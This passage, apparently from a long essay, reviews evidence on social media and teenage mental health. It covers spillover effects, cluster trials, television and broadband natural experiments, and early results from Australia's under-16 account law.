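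Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with the language app Duolingo. If long-time users stop for a week, they will speak almost as well as before, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. They also cite an experiment on X that detected an effect on people who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm, but none on people who switched the other way. That experiment was about politics, and moods may recover faster than opinions.

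A short trial can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would suggest that cigarettes keep people calm and slim.

### Four ways one person's use reaches another

Felton describes four kinds of spillover that could reduce the benefit of quitting alone. Suppose Alice quits but her friends don't:

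- **Shared content:** her friends show her their schoolmates' posts, and she goes on comparing herself with them.
- **Contagion of mood:** if social media makes her friends anxious or depressed, she may pick up their ways of thinking.
- **Exclusion:** her friends mostly socialise online, so she feels left out and has fewer chances to meet them in person.
- **Adaptation of institutions:** news outlets publish gloomier stories because those spread better online, and Alice reads the news.

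Haidt and Rausch emphasize exclusion most. They argue that when teenagers stopped meeting, even those who had never opened an account lost the eye contact, touch and shared food that help people bond. Much of the first three spillovers might disappear if Alice's whole circle of friends quit together, but the fourth would remain unless a large part of the country quit.

### Local and global effects

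A local intervention changes one person while everyone around them carries on as before, and a global intervention changes a whole population at once. The trial planned by New York University's CSMaP is local in this sense, even though it spans 23 countries, because participants cut down their use individually.

Felton defines the two effects precisely. Write *Y*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) for person *i*'s distress, where *a* is 1 if researchers encourage her to quit and 0 if they don't, and *b* is 1 or 0 for everyone else in the same way. In a population of *n* people, the average local-intervention effect is

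ALIE = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1, 0) − *Y*ᵢ(0, 0)]

In words, it is the change in a person's distress if she alone is encouraged to quit, averaged over everybody. The average global-intervention effect is

AGIE = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1, 1) − *Y*ᵢ(0, 0)]

The effect on a society is the average change if everyone is encouraged to quit. It equals the effect of encouraging only one person if other people's use makes no difference to her.

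To see how far apart they can be, suppose that everyone in a school uses social media and that each student's distress, in standard deviations, is

distress = 0.05 × own use + 0.30 × share of schoolmates using

A person's own use is 1 if they are a user and 0 if they are not. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume that everyone does what the researchers ask. The table shows how much distress falls.

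| Who quits | Gain for a student who quits | Gain for a student who carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| Half the school | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The whole school | 0.35 | – |

A student who quits alone gains 0.05, but if the whole school quits, each student gains 0.35. If researchers randomly chose half the students to quit and compared the two halves, they would find a difference of only 0.05, because both halves gain 0.15 from having fewer users around them. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. A survey that compares users with non-users in the same school also misses the gain that both groups share.

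To detect the 0.30, researchers have to compare schools in which different shares of students quit. A cluster-randomised trial does this by randomly assigning whole groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have long used such trials to test new features, yet the academics who worked with Meta assigned people individually.

Spillovers to other people can be far larger than direct effects. In an American election, Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends. But unlike depression, voting is a single act that friends can easily copy.

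### What students would pay to be rid of an app

The best evidence of exclusion comes from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on college students with real money at stake. Haidt and Rausch report that students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When most others on their campus would give up the app too, students would, on average, have paid for this to happen. *Behavioral economics behind social media*, published by index.vn, puts these payments at $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

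The value of TikTok to a student changed from $59 to minus $28 depending on what other students did. For each app, more than half of the students would have preferred a world without it, including a third of TikTok's active users and over half of Instagram's. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The apps make students better off by the usual economic measure, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off once the cost to non-users is included.

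A trial in which individuals quit an app can give the wrong sign for the app's effect on a whole group. Suppose using the app adds 0.05 to a student's distress, and staying off it while everyone else uses it adds 0.10. If one student quits alone, that student's added distress rises from 0.05 to 0.10. If the whole school quits, everyone's added distress falls from 0.05 to 0. A trial of students who quit alone would suggest that the app is good for them, even though they would all be better off without it.

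These experiments, however, measured what students would pay, not how depressed they were. A student may want TikTok gone because it wastes her evenings. Sunstein (2026) raises this possibility in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* because people will pay far less to use the platforms than they demand to give them up.

### Quitting with the family in Indonesia

Felton cites one cluster-randomised trial that measured mental health directly, described in an unpublished 2026 working paper by Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani. The Indonesian polling firm SMRC, which ran the trial with Princeton University, reported the results in *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026). The clusters were households, and the participants were adults in 30 provincial capitals who used social media daily or almost daily.

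The researchers recruited 1,502 people, each from a different household. They asked 399 of them to give up five platforms for a month on their own, and another 701 to do so together with any willing adults in their household. The remaining 402, the control group, carried on as usual. An app blocked the platforms on the quitters' phones. The table gives the change in each group's score, out of 100, compared with the change in the control group.

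| Measure | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Good feelings over bad | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |

People who quit with their household gained twice as much in overall wellbeing as those who quit alone, as Felton's argument would predict. But depression, the outcome most relevant to the social media hypothesis, improved more among those who quit alone. The gains in overall wellbeing were also small, at roughly 0.05 standard deviations for people who quit alone and 0.10 for those who quit with their household. These estimates assume that wellbeing scores at the start followed a bell curve. The average was 71.2 and about 10 per cent of people scored 50 or less, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points.

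After adjusting for age, income and other traits, the researchers found that quitting alone significantly improved only sleep, while quitting with the household significantly improved sleep, anxiety and overall wellbeing. This doesn't show that quitting together works better, because SMRC compared each group only with the control group, and the household group was much larger, which makes it easier for an effect of the same size to reach significance.

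The groups also differed in other ways. Each relative who joined in received between 400,000 and 600,000 rupiah, so homes in the household group received more money, which may have cheered people up. People may also find it easier to stay off social media when their family does too.

However, the trial was far from a global intervention. Felton reports that only about 33 per cent of the other household members quit, and participants' friends and colleagues stayed online. If the extra gain of 0.8 points were real and grew in proportion to the number of household members who quit, it would reach about 2.4 points if all of them did. Felton calls the trial suggestive, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

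### Why nobody can assign shares of the blame

Even a perfect trial in which whole schools quit social media would measure only the effects of a cause, meaning what happens if people change something. The social media hypothesis is about the causes of an effect, meaning what produced something that has already happened. Whether Felton's heart patient survived because of the operation is the same kind of question.

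Statisticians can estimate the probability that one factor caused a single event, such as a death, but only under strong assumptions. One method, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, assumes that the factor never has the opposite effect. For social media, this would mean that it has never improved any teenager's mental health, which Felton thinks very unlikely. A newer method estimates how much of the variation among people at one time is due to a cause, but it is unclear how to include spillovers or effects that change over the years.

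The shares of a trend due to each cause need not add up to 100 per cent either. In the earlier example, where phones and lost independence together raised depression from 8 to 16 per cent, the rate would have been 9 per cent without phones and 10 per cent without the loss of independence. So 88 per cent of the rise would not have happened without phones, and 75 per cent would not have happened without the loss of independence. These shares total 163 per cent, and any rule for scaling them down to 100 is a convention.

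Knowing what caused the rise still matters for policy. Felton argues that ruling out other explanations would provide indirect evidence that keeping a whole generation off social media would have a large effect. It would be weaker evidence that removing people who have already joined would do the same. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a platform to a match on dry tinder, where blowing out the match does little once the fire is burning.

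### Could any result count against the hypothesis?

Critics can fairly complain that spillovers protect the hypothesis from refutation. Its defenders can treat large benefits from quitting as evidence that social media is harmful, and explain small ones by saying the harm is in the spillovers. Haidt and Rausch are open to this complaint because they use the trials to estimate how much depression social media causes, then add that group effects could be much larger. The trials set a minimum for the total harm only if the spillovers are harmful on balance, which is part of what Haidt and Rausch need to prove.

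The hypothesis can be tested if its supporters state how large the spillovers have to be. Assuming a bell curve, the recorded rise in teenage depression from 8 to 15.7 per cent requires the average to shift by 0.40 standard deviations. If the direct harm of joining Facebook equals the benefit of quitting, about 0.06 standard deviations, spillovers have to add 0.34 to explain the whole rise, or 0.16 to explain half of it. If the direct harm is 0.22, the figure Haidt and Rausch prefer, spillovers have to add only 0.18 to explain the whole rise.

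Felton expects that if scale matters, studies of whole schools or countries will find larger effects per person than similar studies of individuals. A trial could also vary the share of students who quit social media across schools and check whether those who keep using it improve too. In the invented school, they gain 0.15 when half of their schoolmates quit. If they gained nothing in a large trial with good compliance, spillovers within schools would be a poor explanation for the trend. Spillovers should also leave teenagers who have never used social media worse off in schools where almost everyone else uses it. The Monitoring the Future data that both sides have analysed can't be used to check this, because they don't identify schools.

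People who believe social media harms teenagers could explain a disappointing school trial by saying that the damage is permanent, or that it works through national institutions such as the news media. Researchers can test both explanations. If the damage is permanent, teenagers who are kept off social media from the start should do much better than those who quit. If gloomier news is to blame, depression should also have risen among middle-aged people, but their rate hardly changed.

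Spillovers also increase the effects of rival causes. If depression spreads between friends, a girl whose father is addicted to opioids can pass her distress on to classmates whose parents are well. A small direct effect therefore counts no more against Odgers's explanation than against Haidt's, and contagion gives no reason to prefer either.

Some spillovers would make quitting alone look better than quitting together. A girl who leaves Instagram may sleep better and still hear about every party, because her friends are on it and tell her. If the whole school left, nobody would pass on the news. Suppose a student's own use adds 0.05 to her distress, but having all her schoolmates online takes away 0.10. Quitting alone would lower her distress by 0.05, but if the whole school quit, it would rise by 0.05. Felton points out that widespread use may also push companies to remove harmful content.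 Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials to understate the harm more often than overstate it, but that is a judgement about which spillovers are stronger, and researchers have measured few of them.

### The bowling league that closes

Putnam's claim about television has the same structure. Suppose a bowling league has 40 members and needs at least 30 to keep going. When television arrives, 12 members start spending their evenings at home. The remaining 28 can't fill the teams, so the league closes and all 40 stop bowling, including those who never bought a set.

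A survey taken afterwards would find that neither heavy nor light viewers in the town belonged to a league. It would show no correlation between viewing and membership, even though television had closed the league. Putnam's estimate that television accounted for a quarter to a half of the decline relied on comparisons between individuals, which can miss this kind of effect. The estimate could therefore have been much too low, though confounding could also have made it too high.

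The league's closure affected everyone, so an equal decline among people who hardly watched television would not have ruled out television as the cause. But the closure doesn't show that television was the cause, because the league would also have closed if 12 members had taken evening jobs, or if the few people who organised it had left to support other causes, as Skocpol believed many did. To find out whether television was responsible, researchers would have to compare whole towns that got it at different times.

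## Comparing places that got television or fast internet earlier and later

Some towns got television years before others, often because of where a transmitter stood, and economists have used these accidents of timing to compare communities. These comparisons are better evidence than Putnam's correlations that television weakened parts of civic life. Similar comparisons for fast internet suggest that it has harmed some young people's mental health, although the size of the harm is much less clear.

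### How the comparison works

Suppose television reaches one town, Easton, in 1950 and another, Weston, in 1955. Between 1948 and 1954, the share of adults who belong to a club falls from 40 to 34 per cent in Easton and from 30 to 28 per cent in Weston. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

(34 − 40) − (28 − 30) = −4

Television seems to have reduced the share of joiners in Easton by 4 points. The calculation uses only changes, so it doesn't matter that Easton had more joiners to begin with. Anything that affected both towns equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

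This comparison is valid only if membership would have changed by the same amount in both towns without television. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether membership was changing at the same rate in both towns before television arrived. If Easton had already been losing a point a year in the 1940s, it would probably have lost those 6 points anyway.

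The comparison also requires that places with and without television don't differ in other ways that affect clubs. If a town got a commuter railway in the same year as television, the railway may have emptied its clubs. Researchers therefore look for places where something unrelated to social life, such as a mountain, determined who got a signal. They can then compare everyone in places with good and bad reception, including people who never bought a set, so the result includes indirect local effects such as the closure of a bowling league.

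Another problem arises when many towns get the technology one after another. If Easton got television first and its clubs are still losing members because of it when Weston gets a signal, Easton is a poor comparison, because its continuing losses will hide Weston's.

### Mountains and television in Java

Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* used a survey of more than 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Mountains between some villages and the city transmitters affected how many channels those villages received. Households could watch about five of the nine channels he asked about. Olken compared villages in the same district that received more or fewer channels, adjusting for altitude, distance from towns and other traits.

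| Outcome | Average | Change per extra channel |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 180 minutes a day | +14 minutes |
| Social groups in the village | 179 | −7% |
| Meetings attended per adult in three months, according to hamlet heads | 11 | −11% |
| Types of group each person took part in | 4.3 | −4% |
| People who trust others in general | 25% | −3.6 points |

Half of the extra time was spent on radio, because villages with good television reception usually have good radio reception too, so Olken could not separate the effects of the two. The number of meetings villagers said they attended also fell by about 4 per cent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

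Informal visits didn't replace the lost meetings. If anything, they declined too, most of all visits to and from homes without a television. Television owners may have preferred to stay in and watch, leaving their neighbours with less company. The fall in trust also suggests that television did more than take up people's evenings.

In his earlier work on Italy, Putnam had argued that places with less social capital are governed worse. Olken could test this because all the villages were building roads with public money. Each extra channel reduced attendance at the project's meetings by about 3 per cent, but just as many people spoke, and they were no less likely to raise problems. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had actually cost. Villages with more channels had no more money missing, and on some measures they had less. So the loss of social capital didn't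 lead to more corruption, at least in this kind of project.

The number of channels was nearly unrelated to 24 other characteristics of the villages once Olken dropped two subdistricts with extreme reception. He then used national data to compare subdistricts in 2003 with the same subdistricts before private television began to spread in 1993. Each new channel cut the share of people who took part in any group by 2.4 percentage points, or by 8 points when he used only the differences in reception due to terrain. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

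Another weakness of the national test is that it relies on village heads' reports of which channels their villages could receive. When Olken used those reports in Java instead of households' answers, he found no significant effect on viewing or on the number of groups. The village heads may have counted channels that were too fuzzy to watch.

### Television, voting and what people watch

Detailed records of who joined American clubs in the 1950s are scarce, but voting records are good. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) compared turnout in about 3,000 counties that got television at different times. The Second World War halted station construction, and regulators froze new licences from 1948 to 1952, so some places waited years longer for television than they otherwise would have.

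Large, rich cities still got television first, and their turnout might have been changing for other reasons. But a station's signal reached about 100 miles. Chicago's stations served both Cook County, which was 99 per cent urban, and Newton County in Indiana, which had no urban population. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties near a big city with similar counties that got television later. He divided the counties into thirds by each of six traits, including population and income. Turnout fell with television in all 18 groups, and the fall was statistically significant in 17.

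Each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.2 percentage points in midterm elections, when Americans vote for Congress but not for president. The estimate for presidential years was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Gentzkow attributes much of this to a loss of political information. People read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio after television arrived, and early television carried little political news, especially about local races. In 1952, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates for Congress. Television could reduce voting this way without keeping anyone from a club meeting, the kind of harm Putnam emphasised.

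In Italy, state television was already available everywhere when Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, began to spread in the early 1980s. Mediaset showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and light entertainment, and had no news until 1991. About half the population could receive a good signal by 1985, and nearly everyone could by 1990. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) compared municipalities at similar distances from transmitters but with different terrain in between.

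People who were under 10 in 1985 and lived where the signal was stronger were less likely to belong to a voluntary association as adults. The difference was 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of signal strength, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 19 points. They were also less interested in politics and did worse in numeracy tests. Durante and colleagues found no clear effect on membership among people who were older in 1985.

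This fits Putnam's belief that growing up with television matters more than watching it as an adult, though he couldn't test this with his own surveys. But nobody recorded how many people watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so Durante and colleagues had to infer viewing from the broadcast signal. Gentzkow's results also show that turnout can change too quickly for a new generation to be the cause.

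Research from Norway suggests that what people watch matters as much as how long they watch. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found that public television could increase political participation when it spread in the 1960s and 1970s. *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that cable television, which spread after 1981, reduced turnout in local elections and exposed people to less political information. Pippa Norris had argued in 1996 that news and entertainment should have different effects, but her evidence was only correlational.

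### Why British and German broadband gave different answers

British engineers laid out the telephone network in the 1930s, when the length of the wire between a house and its exchange made no difference to a call. Broadband later used the same copper wires, but a longer wire meant a slower connection. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) uses household surveys from 1997 to 2017 to test whether people close to an exchange changed differently from people further away.

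They had not done so before broadband. From 2005 on, living 1.8 kilometres closer reduced a person's chance of taking part in a civic organisation by 4.7 per cent, and by 7.8 per cent for groups such as volunteering associations. These are relative changes, so if 40 in every 100 people took part, a 4.7 per cent fall would leave about 38. Friendships did not change significantly.

A similar accident kept fast internet out of parts of East Germany for years. In the 1990s the state telephone company installed an advanced fibre-optic network in areas containing 11 per cent of East German households, but the network turned out to be incompatible with DSL, the standard broadband technology. In *Surfing Alone?*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann found no sign that homes with broadband lost social capital. Their combined index, which covers outings, visits, volunteering and politics, even showed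 a significant gain.

Geraci and colleagues explain the contrast by how people used the internet. Germans were already more engaged in civic life and went online more to take part in community affairs, while Britons used the internet more for shopping and private entertainment. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing both results, and almost any two countries differ in several ways that could explain a contrast. The German results also don't all agree. Bauernschuster and colleagues cite another study, co-written by Falck, in which the internet reduced turnout in West Germany, although they themselves found no such effect in the East.

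Different methods may explain some of the disagreement. The test based on the fibre mistake gave imprecise estimates for most activities, so it could have missed a fall as small as the British one. Bauernschuster and colleagues also followed individuals as they got broadband, which gave more precise estimates, but those people had chosen to get it, perhaps because their social lives were changing. The two indexes also count different things. If broadband makes it easier to arrange a drink with friends and more tempting to skip a committee meeting, an index that combines both can rise while committees lose members.

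The German data end in 2009, when few people there had smartphones. But the British effect was much the same before and after newer online services arrived, so the difference in dates is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Facebook, broadband and young people's minds

The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, mentioned earlier, comes closest to testing social media itself. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates when colleges gained access with a large national survey of students' health. Access to Facebook worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, by their estimate about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, but the method accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and mental health at the early and late colleges had not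 been diverging before Facebook arrived.

This figure should include much of the spillover between students, yet it is not much larger than the 0.060 for adults who quit Facebook individually in the 2020 trial. If group effects were many times larger than individual ones, the gap should have been much wider. But the comparison is rough, because the studies measured mental health differently, and one tested joining Facebook while the other tested quitting it. Facebook in 2005 also had no news feed or stream of recommended videos, and its users were several years older than the girls Haidt worries about most.

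Studies of broadband cover younger people and later years. Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Net?*, used Italian hospital records from 2001 to 2013 and, like the British study, the distance to old telephone infrastructure. Fast internet increased diagnosed mental disorders among younger cohorts but not older ones. Marta Golin reported in 2022 that broadband in Germany worsened women's mental health, especially young women's, but not men's.

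*High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also uses hospital records, in this case from Spain. The telephone company Telefónica laid fibre earlier in some areas than in others, for reasons that had more to do with history and politics than with residents' incomes or ages. Adolescents' behavioural and mental health cases increased with fibre coverage, according to a VoxEU article on the study. Most areas already had slower broadband, so this is the effect of a faster connection and not of going online for the first time.

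Some of the extra hospital cases may reflect girls seeking help more often, since a fast connection lets them look up their symptoms. Anonymous surveys avoid part of this problem. Churchill and Johnson (2026), in *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S*, used the CDC's school surveys from 2009 to 2019. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a state's broadband access was associated with a rise of 9.3 to 16.5 per cent in the share of teenagers who had thought about suicide. If the share had been 16 in every 100, that would be an additional 1.5 to 2.6 teenagers per 100.

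The increase was clearest among girls, who also reported more cyberbullying and dissatisfaction with their bodies, while fewer boys said they slept enough. Haidt would expect these harms. But states are large and differ in many ways, and those that gained broadband fastest may also have changed in other ways that affect teenagers.

Kathryn Johnson, who co-wrote that study, also found the opposite for adults in *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* (Johnson and Persico, 2024), which examined American counties between 2000 and 2008. A 10 per cent increase in the proportion of residents with broadband access reduced suicides by about 1 per cent and improved self-reported mental health. Poverty and unemployment also fell, and the benefits were concentrated among people aged 25 to 64. Johnson and Persico conclude that broadband probably prevented suicides by improving the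 local economy.

The two American results are compatible, since broadband can help a father find a job and also expose his daughter to bullying. They also show why none of these broadband studies can isolate the effect of social media. If the father's job makes his daughter happier, the estimate for teenagers will understate the harm of what she sees online. If she loses sleep to games or late-night videos, the estimate will include harm that social media didn't cause. To attribute the whole effect to social media, a researcher would have to assume that broadband affects teenagers in no other way.

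### From a gap between places to a national trend

Comparing early and late towns removes the effect of a recession that hit both, but it also removes any effect of the technology that reached everyone at once. If the technology made news gloomier, for example, that news would reach unconnected towns too, so the gap between early and late towns would not include the shared harm, however large it was.

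The comparison also ends once the last places get the technology. In Gentzkow's data, turnout in early and late counties moved more or less together after 1952, when the late ones were getting television too. Television may have kept reducing turnout at the same rate everywhere, or its effect may have been fading. To estimate the total effect by 1970, he had to choose a model of how the effect changes over time and between counties. The table gives his results outside the South. Average turnout there fell by 11 percentage points in midterm elections and 13 in presidential ones between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century.

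| Assumed effect of television | Midterm loss, in points | Share of decline | Presidential loss, in points | Share of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every county and every year | 4.1 | 37% | 1.3 | 10% |
| Differs between counties, same every year | 9.5 | 86% | 6.2 | 48% |
| Differs between counties, can change over time | 5.6 | 50% | 3.1 | 24% |

Gentzkow prefers the last model and concludes from it that television caused between a quarter and a half of the decline. Putnam attributed the same share of the fall in social capital to television, but he was measuring a different outcome and relied on correlations across individuals, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

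The same rough calculation can be applied to the Facebook result. If social media had worsened American teenagers' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and mental health follows a bell curve, the share with a major depressive episode would have risen from 8 per cent to about 9.3 per cent. That is about a sixth of the increase between 2010 and 2019. Social media's true share of the increase could be larger if today's platforms are more harmful than early Facebook or if harm builds up over years, and smaller if teenagers have learned to cope with the platforms.

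A technology can harm civic life without causing an overall decline. In Olken's national data, which covered four types of social group, the average Indonesian village had 2.8 types in 1990 and 3.2 in 2003. Private television spread during those years, and he estimated that each new channel reduced the number of types by 0.014. Five new channels would therefore have reduced it by about 0.07, while the actual number rose by 0.4.

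## School phone bans and minimum ages as tests

The television and broadband studies compared places as they gained a technology, whereas a ban takes one away from a whole age group at once. A ban therefore looks like the large experiment that research on social media lacks. Unlike the trials described earlier, a national minimum age covers nearly every young teenager in a country and can last for years.

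A ban tests the social media hypothesis only if it makes teenagers use social media less. If they use it as much as before, the ban is unlikely to change their mental health, even if the platforms harm them.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. Even if every platform complied perfectly, a 14-year-old could still watch YouTube without an account (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*).

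The government soon announced that the law "is working". In *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells cited as evidence the number of accounts that platforms had closed or restricted within days.

eSafety, the online safety regulator, designed the official evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. It uses children's own reports of what they do. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law with their answers in March and April 2026.

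| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13 per cent of the children went from having an account to having none, but only 3 per cent also stopped using the platforms. The other 10 per cent kept using them without an account of their own. Among children who still had an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common reason for still having one was that the account listed them as 16 or over. Only 7 per cent had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, and few needed to because the platforms were hardly checking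 ages.

Boys said they used social media less often than before the law, but girls did not. That makes these early results even less useful for testing a theory mainly about girls.

The survey also shows that the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of use. Before the law, the children had used an average of 1.36 accounts in the previous four weeks, counting no more than one per platform. Australia has roughly two million children of these ages, so they had about 2.7 million such accounts, far fewer than the 4.7 million in the announcement. Many of the closed accounts must have been dormant or duplicates, or belonged to people of other ages.

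### What the BMJ study could detect

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (BMJ, 2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the law and 408 of them again about three months after it. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. That figure seems too low, because it appears to count participants who dropped out as non-users. Without the dropouts, it is about 95 per cent, compared with 96 per cent before the law.

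The table shows how those who still used the platforms got access. They could give more than one answer.

| Means of access | Ages 12–13 | Ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account | 54% | 68% |
| Someone else's account | 29% | 9% |
| A fake account | 15% | 19% |
| A private browser window | 11% | 6% |
| A VPN or proxy server | 3% | 2% |

To isolate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be very similar, except that the law applies only to the younger group. A sudden jump in use at 16 would therefore suggest that the law was working.

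The study found no clear jump at 16, but only 87 participants were close enough to that age to be included in the main comparison of daily use. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −92 to +83, so the study might have missed an effect even if the law had halved daily use.

The plain percentages are a little more informative. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. Subtracting one change from the other suggests that the law reduced daily use by 18 percentage points. But the older group had only about 100 people, and other things also change at 16 in Australia, such as eligibility for a learner's driving licence.

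With a larger sample, this method would still rely on teenagers close to 16, who have often used social media for years and can legally return within months. Barnes and colleagues think that the law may do most for children who have not yet started using social media, and that its full effects may take a decade to appear.

The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. A drinking age can be worth having even if some teenagers still drink, but researchers could learn little about alcohol's effects from a law that left nearly all teenagers drinking as before.

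Enforcement may improve, so the surveys from the first three months may describe the law at its weakest. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that eSafety was investigating five platforms and that the government planned to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Meta had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June, over 500,000 of them before the law took effect (Meta, 2026). iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports twice as many for the first year.

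### How weak compliance hides an effect

eSafety found no change in children's psychological distress, wellbeing, self-esteem or sleep quality. Ferguson argues that the ban "didn't work", which is a reasonable description of its first few months. But unchanged mental health is no evidence against Haidt if use hardly changed either.

Suppose that giving up social media really improves a teenager's mental health by 0.22 standard deviations, the figure Haidt and Rausch prefer. If only 15 per cent of those covered by a ban give it up, and the others neither gain nor lose, the average improvement is

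0.15 × 0.22 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.033

standard deviations. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, a gain of about one and a half points for each quitter becomes less than a quarter of a point for the whole group. The next table shows how many people a study would need to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect, if it compared two equal groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Share who give up social media | Average effect | People needed in each group |
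|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | about 320 |
| 50% | 0.11 | about 1,300 |
| 15% | 0.033 | about 14,400 |
| 4.4% | 0.010 | about 167,000 |

The last row uses the fall in eSafety's measure of use, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. This may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out children who cut down without stopping. But the children who stop most easily may be light users with little to gain.

Suppose a survey finds no average change, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. If 15 per cent of the children gave up social media, the effect on those children could be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.33 standard deviations (0.05 / 0.15). That range includes Haidt and Rausch's estimate, no effect, and a substantial benefit from using social media.

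An improvement would be hard to interpret too. If average distress fell by 0.1 standard deviations but only 4.4 per cent of children stopped, those children would have to improve by an average of more than two standard deviations to account for it. Another cause would be more likely, and young Australians' distress was already falling before the law, according to Ferguson's figures.

These calculations assume that children who keep using social media are unaffected, but spillovers could affect them too. The share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. A girl who has never had an account may feel better simply because she thinks fewer of her friends have one.

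### What the later surveys will need

eSafety planned further surveys at 6, 12 and 24 months, along with phone tracking and administrative records. Barnes and colleagues planned theirs for December 2026, and *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* describes another study that will question young people four times. Stronger enforcement would make all of these more useful, but they would still need a good comparison group.

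An 11-year-old at the start of a two-year study is 13 by the end, an age at which social media use would normally have risen and depression often becomes more common. A law that slowed both increases could look like a failure in a simple before-and-after comparison. The time of year can also affect the results. The children eSafety surveyed did more homework after the law, but the first survey took place around the end of the Australian school year, when they may have had less to do.

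Researchers could avoid the problem of ageing by comparing each new group of 13-year-olds with 13-year-olds from earlier years. But O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026) warn in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment* that many studies find 13- to 15-year-olds through social media advertisements. If researchers must now recruit through parents and schools, they may reach different kinds of teenagers, and average mental health scores could change even if nobody's mental health did.

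A much better test would need phone records showing that use had fallen by, say, half. Researchers could then compare the change in under-16s' mental health with the change among slightly older Australians and among teenagers in similar countries without an age limit. If nothing improved after several years, that would be strong evidence against the claim that current use does large and reversible harm. It would also weaken the claim about the 2010s, although defenders of that claim could still say that the platforms or their users had changed since then.

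### Indonesia and the American states

Indonesia began applying its own minimum age of 16 in March 2026, and platforms have since closed millions of accounts. As in Australia, the number of closed accounts does not measure how many children stopped using social media. But Indonesia is far more populous, and internet access varies greatly between its islands. Researchers could compare districts where most teenagers used social media before the rule with districts where few did. If the rule reduces use and improves mental health, mental health should improve more in the first group.

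For that they need data from before March 2026. The Indonesia National Adolescent Mental Health Survey interviewed more than 5,000 pairs of adolescents and carers in 2021, and found that about one adolescent in twenty had had a mental disorder in the past year. It is a useful national baseline, but it dates from the pandemic, so any later improvement could be a recovery from the pandemic's effects. It is also too small to give reliable figures for individual districts. PISA also covers Indonesia, but it misses teenagers who have left school.

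In the United States, Geraghty and Goldstein count 12 states with some kind of restriction, with age limits from 14 to 18. Courts have blocked most of these laws, at least in part, on free speech grounds. If some laws take effect years before others and change what teenagers do, researchers could make staggered comparisons like those used for television.

### Phone bans in schools

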